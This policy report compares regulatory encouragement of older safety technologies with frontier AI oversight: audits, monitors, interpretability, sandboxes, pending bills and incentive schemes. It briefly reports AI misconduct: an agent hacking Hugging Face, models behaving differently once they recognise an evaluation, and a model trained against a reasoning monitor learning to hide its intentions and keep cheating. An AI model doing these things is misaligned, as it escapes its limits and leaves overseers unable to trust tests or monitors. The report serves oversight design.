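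The regulators who encourage a new technology are often not the ones who decide on applications, so a company has to plan without knowing which reviewer it will get. GAO reports that a consulting firm hired by the FDA advised the agency in March 2022 to tell industry more about its expertise with new methods. Three of the companies and industry groups that GAO interviewed wanted the FDA to be more open about its experience of approving these methods. This would help, but a company would still have to guess how far another firm's approval applied to its own drug.

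Medicare set general conditions in advance for hospitals offering the heart-valve procedure. Until 2019, a hospital starting a programme needed at least 50 aortic valve replacements in the previous year, 1,000 heart catheterisations and two qualified surgeons, among other things. It could tell largely from its own records whether it qualified. The FRA's brake rule also set general conditions in advance. Hospitals took up the procedure, but railroads did not take up the brakes. Opening access to everyone who meets set conditions therefore does not guarantee uptake, though it does show whether restricted access was the obstacle.

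General conditions suit a technology whose risks engineers already understand. They would have suited reactor software poorly in the 1990s, when nobody could say in advance which designs were safe. The NRC eventually used them only for less critical systems.

Agencies say that slow uptake is mostly due to causes outside their control. FDA officials told GAO this, and GAO agreed that many factors contribute, including some the agency cannot influence. The FDA sets no target for how many approvals its manufacturing research should lead to, because companies decide whether to apply. This explanation is convincing for freight brakes, where the regulator had removed its own obstacles, and for Turkey Point, where the owner could not get materials. It is less convincing for the NRC, whose rules made owners spend most of the money before they had a decision.

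The reply also applies only to agencies, not to government as a whole. The FDA cannot pay for a factory or set a date for replacing old ones without new powers or money. Congress can provide both, and did so for sewage plants and train control. When a safety agency's encouragement fails because the technology is unprofitable, it is for legislators to decide whether the public should pay for it or firms should be forced to.

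### What wider research adds

Economists have studied how regulation affects invention much more than how it affects uptake. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah conclude that the effect depends on the type of rule, the industry and the size of the firm. Environmental rules generally encourage green innovation, while price controls and drug approval more often hold innovation back. In *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined 58 papers and also found that environmental rules generally had a positive effect. The hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, is that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that help firms compete.

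Most of this research measures patents and research spending, but the seven technologies mostly existed already. A rule can lead to many patents without changing factories much. In Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah's review, one study found that environmental rules in Europe raised patenting without changing productivity, and another found that closer monitoring and enforcement gave American manufacturers no extra reason to innovate. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah also note that most studies look at one type of rule in one established industry, so there is little research on how rules work together.

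In *The Interactive Impact of Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Cultural Values on Technology Adoption*, Antolin-Lopez, York and colleagues (2026) compared how much renewable power established electricity companies installed in 27 EU countries from 1998 to 2009, when renewable power still cost more than fossil fuels. According to the researchers' summary, *Why Companies Adopt New Technology Before It Pays Off*, guaranteed prices and competitive tenders were associated with more renewable capacity. Quotas, which oblige companies to produce a share of their power from renewables, had no significant effect by themselves, but they worked better in countries where people placed more value on protecting the environment.

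The European evidence on quotas seems to contradict the history of train control, where a mandate achieved what encouragement had not. Both findings may hold if a mandate works only when firms expect the government to keep it, which is more likely where voters care. Fatal crashes gave Congress a reason to keep the train control mandate. The European evidence is also correlational, and countries that chose quotas may have differed in other ways.

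The same researchers found that guaranteed prices worked better where more new renewable-energy companies were starting up, probably because the newcomers showed that the technology could work and make money. Newcomers can rarely do this in rail or nuclear power. In the car market, the newcomer Tesla was among the leaders in fitting automatic braking in 2017. In medical devices, Rogers found that the number of first-time entrants rose by 600 per cent after the FDA moved some types of device out of its strictest class.

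### The limits of seven cases

All seven cases are American. The foreign comparisons within them, such as South Africa's coal trains and France's digital reactors, show that the same technology can spread faster under different conditions. This evidence does not show whether encouragement would work better in a country where the regulator and the firms have a closer relationship, or where the state owns the railway.

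This report also covers only documented cases. Auditors tend to investigate programmes that have disappointed Congress, while a technology that spreads quietly after a few helpful meetings leaves much less of a record. The cases here therefore probably make encouragement look worse than it is.

Much of the evidence about motives comes from people with something to gain. Drug companies and banks would like lighter rules, carmakers and NHTSA would like credit for their agreement, and agencies would rather blame the market than themselves. GAO warns that its 15 drug interviews and its interviews with rail experts do not represent their whole industries. Comparisons within the cases, such as those between reactor controls that did and did not need approval, or between braking systems and cruise control in the same cars, deserve more trust because they depend less on what people say about their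 reasons. However, none was a controlled experiment.

The largest gap in the evidence is that only one of the seven cases was fast, and it had nearly every advantage. Carmakers needed no approval, could fit the system one model at a time, could use it to attract buyers, and had publicly promised to fit it by a set date. Nobody can tell from these cases which of those advantages were necessary.

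## What the cases mean for AI regulators

Several governments are deciding how to regulate the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Their regulators could end up in the FDA's position, able to keep a model off the market and also wanting its developer to use better safety methods. Most of the methods they might favour are more like the banks' detectors than the carmakers' brakes, because they reveal danger that someone else then has to deal with.

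### Four methods and how far developers use them

In independent testing, people outside the company try to make a model do harm, for instance by asking it for help with a weapon or giving it a chance to break into a computer. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the US government's AI institute test their models before release. Regular auditing is newer. In September 2026 six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a White House accord that included independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it had no means of enforcement, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the six promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, which suggests that a standing safety auditor was not yet normal. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according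 to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

Monitoring applies to agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing and running software. A monitor, often a second model, checks the steps and can stop the agent or call a person. The hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, by an OpenAI agent in July 2026 showed why this matters. The six companies also promised to form internal teams to monitor model safety by 31 December. But having a team is little evidence of what share of agents run under a monitor, and the companies publish nothing like the carmakers' yearly tables that would show this. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained that the public cannot tell whether companies follow best practice or even their own commitments.

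In interpretability checks, researchers search a model's internal calculations for patterns that correspond to something meaningful, such as an attempt to deceive. This could reveal that a model gives safe answers only because it has recognised a test. Anthropic used interpretability in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. None of the December deadlines names the method, and it is probably the least settled of the four.

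Marking identifies images, sound or text as AI-made, using either a label in the file or an invisible pattern in the content. Google has put invisible marks in images from some of its models since 2023, and OpenAI began attaching labels to its images in 2024. The EU AI Act requires marking. A mark helps only if the websites that carry the content read it and tell their users, so marking has a milder version of the network problem that freight brakes had.

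### Rules that compel and measures that encourage

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main compulsory part | Main encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partly in force | Duties for high-risk uses and frontier models | Sandboxes |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | Plans for a public computing cluster |
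| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | – |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Applies from the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | – |
| MONITOR bill | Before Congress | Approval before release | – |
| SAFE AI bill | Discussion draft | Government testing, binding standards, power to block a model | – |
| White House accord | First deadlines on 31 December | – | Voluntary audits and internal controls |

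The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These laws require companies to publish and report information but mostly let them choose their own safety methods. California, for example, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but doesn't require them to use any. If customers paid attention, such disclosures could work as car safety ratings did.

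New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue, so the fine alone will not change many decisions. Illinois was the first state to require annual audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement gives auditors a reason to hire staff and develop methods before 2028.

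AI regulators will need time for evaluation and audit methods to develop. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, warns that the framework's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Until those methods exist, an auditor may be able to check only whether a company followed its own plan, so a company that followed a poor plan would pass.

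The MONITOR bill in Congress would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI bill would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. A third bill, FRONTIER, would set no binding federal safety standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. SAFE AI would also introduce civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

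The bills differ in who would judge an unfamiliar safety method. Under SAFE AI, government staff would judge it, and they might be as short of time as the FDA's reviewers. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations. If developers can choose among these organisations, a developer with a new monitor could go to one that understands it, but a developer with a weak model could look for the most lenient one.

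### Sandboxes and security institutes

The EU AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox or join another's. Firms can choose whether to take part. In August 2025 the researcher Deirdre Ahern found that only Spain's sandbox was running, five more were in development, four countries had said they intended to set one up, and 16 had announced no plans (cited in Marcelin, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, 2026). Spain's had begun with 12 high-risk systems. More sandboxes may have opened since, but governments have less reason to hurry because the EU has moved their deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

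The same amendments postponed the rules that the sandboxes were meant to prepare firms for. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. If a company joined Spain's sandbox early to be ready on time, its rivals can now learn from its experience and have sixteen more months to prepare. The amendments also give firms more freedom to test in real conditions outside a sandbox. The trade association ACT welcomes this in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), but the extra freedom gives firms less reason to join a sandbox.

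Sandboxes can still be useful. Marcelin cites studies suggesting that they reduced legal uncertainty in financial technology and raised investment, although the World Bank warned that paperwork and limited resources could outweigh the gains. In December 2025 Spain's authority published guidelines based on its early experience. These let later firms learn from the first ones without waiting for their own review, an advantage drug companies lacked. On 4 December 2026 EU governments agreed common principles for sandboxes in all industries, which include keeping the burden on firms and authorities low, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

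The EU's sandboxes favour small companies with particular products, but the makers of frontier models are few and very large, and for them the Act relies on compulsion. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to their models, and its evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A team of 36 will struggle to investigate incidents and learn new safety methods at the same time.

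Government AI security institutes are closer to pure encouragement. Britain's institute tests frontier models but cannot block them. It gives away testing software it wrote, and in 2025 it helped launch a £15 million fund for research on alignment, or making AI systems do what their designers intend. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also tested models by agreement with their developers. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system of voluntary federal reviews for new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

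In the United States, the distinction between invitation and permission is already unclear. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licences would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. SAFE AI would go further and let CAISI require limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow. If an institute recommended a monitor and then had to judge models that relied on it, the institute would face the objection that Congress raised against the Atomic Energy Commission.

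### Arbel's case for rewards

In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, makes the fullest argument for encouraging AI safety. Arbel argues from four premises that governments should reward safety work.

In April 2026 he saw little support in Washington for mandates, and thought credits and purchasing would pass more easily because they impose no compliance costs. Part of this premise is now out of date, since Congress has three bills that would let the government block a model. But none is law, and in September Trump still opposed federal legislation. A tax credit would also need an act of Congress, so it would face some of the same obstacle.

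Arbel also argues that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules, and that rewards would produce that knowledge. As he puts it, "We do not yet have the three-point seat belt for AI." The Institute for Security and Technology's warning about missing methods supports his argument. So does the history of train control, where the mandate relied on designs developed during the voluntary years.

His third concern is culture. Regulators cannot watch everything inside a company, so he wants to strengthen the people there who care about safety. He cites the nuclear industry, which set up its own body for safety standards after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. But the industry was already under the NRC and had just had a serious accident, so fear probably motivated it more than reward did. His other example is Volvo, which shared its three-point seat belt with competitors in 1959. Sharing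 the design was not enough to make it spread quickly. US law required belts in new cars in 1968, and wearing them took decades to become normal.

Finally, he considers the measures cheap and compatible with any later rule. They are certainly compatible, but whether they are cheap depends on how much money goes to developers who would have done the work anyway. Paying for such work was the main weakness of the wastewater grants.

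| Arbel's tool | What it would change for the developer | Closest evidence from the older cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for safety research | Lowers the cost (C) | Most wastewater officials said the grants had not affected their choice |
| Tax credit for customers who buy certified systems | Raises the benefit (B) | Safety ratings helped carmakers sell automatic braking |
| Priority in government purchasing and lighter compliance | Raises B and may shorten delay (D) | Inspection relief was too small to sell freight brakes |
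| Patents that the owner must license at modest royalties | Raises B for the inventor and lowers C for rivals | Freight railroads settled on one core design for train control |
| A presidential medal and a public ranking | Raises B through reputation | Published progress tables may have hurried the slowest carmakers |

Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which led drug companies to develop hundreds of treatments for rare diseases. Those companies were also rich, and he argues that the credit worked by changing where they spent their next dollar. His AI example is OpenAI, which promised a safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured but, he writes, gave it 1 to 2 per cent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has proposed its own tax incentive, adds that OpenAI disbanded the team within a year.

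The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A company can sell a treatment for a rare disease, and the Act also gave the company a period without competition, whereas better monitoring mostly protects people other than the developer. The credit would reduce C, but if a developer's main worry is losing a month of sales to a competitor, the credit would not address it.

The credit for customers looks more promising because it works through the market. Arbel gives the example of a 10 per cent tax credit for using a certified system, which would also reach foreign developers who want American customers. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) also proposes taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spending the money on public safety work.

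Arbel's evidence for prizes is weaker than it looks. He cites an estimate that the Baldrige Award, a government prize for quality, returned benefits worth about 820 times its cost. He also notes that workplaces in a federal safety recognition scheme have injury rates about half their industries' averages. But workplaces with few injuries are the most likely to apply, so the scheme may have caused only part of the difference.

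### When safety scores track capability

All these rewards depend on telling safer systems from less safe ones. Arbel concedes that scores on many AI safety tests rise with general capability. A model that understands questions better will make fewer false statements, even if its developer did no safety work. Governments could therefore end up paying developers simply for making models more powerful.

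Suppose a developer's old model scored 65 on a safety test and its new one scores 80. If models with the new one's general ability typically score 78, the safety team's work accounts for 2 of the 15 points gained. A credit for all 15 would mostly subsidise gains in general ability.

In reply to the concern that developers could misuse safety subsidies, Arbel points to the audits and sworn statements that he and Eyal-Cohen include in their tax plan. He adds that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so diverting a modest safety subsidy would gain them little and could embarrass them. He also thinks prestige is harder to fake than a tax return, because a lab cannot stay at the top of a public ranking without real technical achievement.

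This addresses fraud better than it addresses honest mislabelling. The 24 doubtful wastewater projects that GAO found required no elaborate schemes. The label brought in money, and officials had little time to check it. If developers are already spending all they want on capability, relabelling some of that work as safety costs them almost nothing. A public ranking does not solve this either, because the most capable model would tend to top it without extra effort from its developer.

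An AI regulator could compare each model with others of similar ability and reward only the difference in safety, much as the car safety researchers accounted for the fact that newer cars crash less anyway. It could also pay for published methods instead of scores, as GAO once proposed for sewage treatment, so that rivals and auditors could try to reproduce the results.

### A worked example

Suppose a law like MONITOR is in force and a developer needs approval to release a model. The regulator accepts a fixed test in which the model answers questions about dangerous subjects and attempts some risky tasks. The developer has built a better tool, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity while it works and catches deception the test misses. The regulator has never assessed such a monitor.

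In this invented example, amounts are in millions of dollars. Replacing the test would be worth 60 (B) to the developer, because there would be fewer costly incidents and less checking by hand, and would cost 20 (C). The regulator would need an extra month (D), during which the developer would lose 100 (R) in profit. There is a 2 per cent chance (q) that the regulator refuses the new evidence, which would cost the developer 500 (L) in rework and lost sales.

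**60 − 20 − 1 × 100 − 0.02 × 500 = −70**

The developer keeps the old test even if the monitor would spare other people far more than $70 million of harm. The main reason is the extra month of delay, without which the developer would gain $30 million by switching.

| Remedy | What changes | Result for the developer, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −70 |
| Approve the method apart from the model | Extra review falls to three days, chance of refusal to 1 per cent | 60 − 20 − 10 − 5 = +25 |
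| Early meetings | Extra review falls to half a month, chance of refusal to 1 per cent | 60 − 20 − 50 − 5 = −15 |
| Run both, with no penalty for what the monitor finds | No extra review, but the developer pays for two systems | 40 − 30 − 4 = +6 |
| Deadline with a penalty of 200 | Keeping the old test costs 100 on average if the government enforces half the time | −70, against −100 for refusing |

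On these figures, approving the monitor separately helps most, because the regulator can review it while no model is waiting. The regulator would still need a few days with each new model to check that the monitor can read it. The FDA's designation programme turned away technologies without full-scale data, which suggests that this gain is harder to achieve in practice than on paper. A frontier developer should be able to produce such data more easily, because it can test the monitor on its own earlier models.

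Early meetings were enough for the invented firm in the first section, but they leave the AI developer $15 million short. Although the meetings cut delay by the same proportion in both examples, the AI developer loses five times as much for each remaining month of delay. A regulator that offers only advice should expect little from companies in a race.

In the fourth remedy, the old test still decides whether the developer may release the model, and the monitor runs alongside it. The benefit falls to 40, because the developer cannot stop using the old test, and the cost rises to 30. The monitor may also find a serious fault. Suppose the chance of this is 4 per cent, pausing the model to fix the fault costs 100, and penalties would cost another 400. With the penalties, the expected loss from a fault is 20, so running the monitor would leave the developer 10 worse off. If the regulator waives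 them, the expected loss is 4 and the developer is 6 better off.

That waiver is a safe harbour, and its wording would matter as much as the wording of the pilot promises in the banking case. A regulator cannot promise to ignore a dangerous model, but it can promise not to punish a developer for having missed a fault that its new monitor later revealed, provided the developer reports the fault at once and stops the model if necessary. The EU AI Act already offers similar protection inside a sandbox, where a firm that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines for breaching the Act, though it remains liable for harm to others.

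American law offers less. A bill from July 2026 would let AI companies share information about security threats, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). A supporter quoted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says it would remove antitrust barriers. The bill mainly addresses outside attacks, such as rivals copying a model, and would not clearly protect a developer that found a fault in its own model. Developers have reason to fear looking for such faults, since OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack and a monitor's logs could become evidence in the next such case. SAFE AI would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would give them a good reason to prevent harm, but without some protection for prompt reporting, it could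 also discourage them from recording it.

A deadline removes the advantage of waiting for others to go first, since every developer has to teach the regulator at about the same time. In the example, developers refuse once they put the chance of paying the penalty below 35 per cent. A deadline is also the only remedy that forces a developer to accept a loss, so the regulator needs good evidence that the monitor works. Parallel running could supply that evidence, so a regulator might start with it, approve the monitor separately once it has matched the old test on several successive models, and then set a deadline. The regulator should say in advance what counts as matching, or developers could end up like the banks, paying for both systems indefinitely.

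### Where the comparison with older industries fails

AI changes much faster than the technologies in the other cases. A freight train's stopping distance and the drug in a tablet stay roughly the same for years, but AI capabilities can change within months. The NRC took more than three years over Limerick's reactor controls, and Hashim and colleagues think that even the 18 months before most of SAFE AI's measures would apply is too long. A monitor that works on one model may give wrong results on its successor, so its approval might expire before it had been much use. Delay is also more dangerous with AI, because keeping an old test may leave the public with a risk that grows with every release, while doctors and regulators knew the risk of keeping batch drug production well.

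Some AI models can also recognise an evaluation and behave differently in it, which brakes cannot do. A good record in trials is therefore weaker evidence for an AI system than for a brake.

Having only a few frontier AI developers both helps and hinders a regulator. An agency could bring them all together, as happened with the 20 carmakers. Each developer also releases many models, so one that spends a month teaching the regulator about a monitor can benefit from that work in later releases, whereas a drug company with a single product cannot. But with so few firms, there is no comparison group to show whether a policy worked, and if they all miss a deadline, the government may have to move it, as Congress did for the railroads. The White House accord is similar in form to the carmakers' agreement but weaker. It sets only broad requirements for what auditors should assess, while the carmakers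 had a specific braking test and had to publish their progress.

In most of the older cases, engineers knew that the favoured technology worked and were arguing about cost, reliability or approval. Of the four AI methods, only some forms of testing and marking have reached that stage. Interpretability is closer to the experimental sewage plants, where it made sense to pay for trials and publish the failures. A government could also offer to cover a developer's losses if an approved monitor failed, but the wastewater programme's replacement guarantee shows that such an offer needs dedicated funding.

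The most serious difference is the harm a regulator could do by endorsing the wrong thing. A poor sewage plant pollutes one river until the town replaces it, but a poor AI test could become the standard that every developer builds its models to pass, even though it misses the real danger. Developers might stop funding alternatives, and newcomers with a better idea would face the burden of proof that Huber described. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the EU AI Act as a space for continual experiment. Such experiment reduces the risk of getting stuck with a poor test, but it makes the rules less stable, and in the older cases firms often responded to changing rules by waiting.

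Training a model against a monitor that a regulator has endorsed can make the monitor less reliable. In experiments that OpenAI published in 2025, researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor reading its written reasoning caught it planning to cheat. The model learned to hide its intentions and often went on cheating. A developer under pressure to pass a monitor might train a model to do this without meaning to, and the regulator would see better results from a more dangerous model. The insurers' institute that rated automatic braking dropped its test once nearly every car passed. An AI regulator would need to be at least as willing to retire a monitor it had recommended, and until then it would need to forbid developers from training their models against it.
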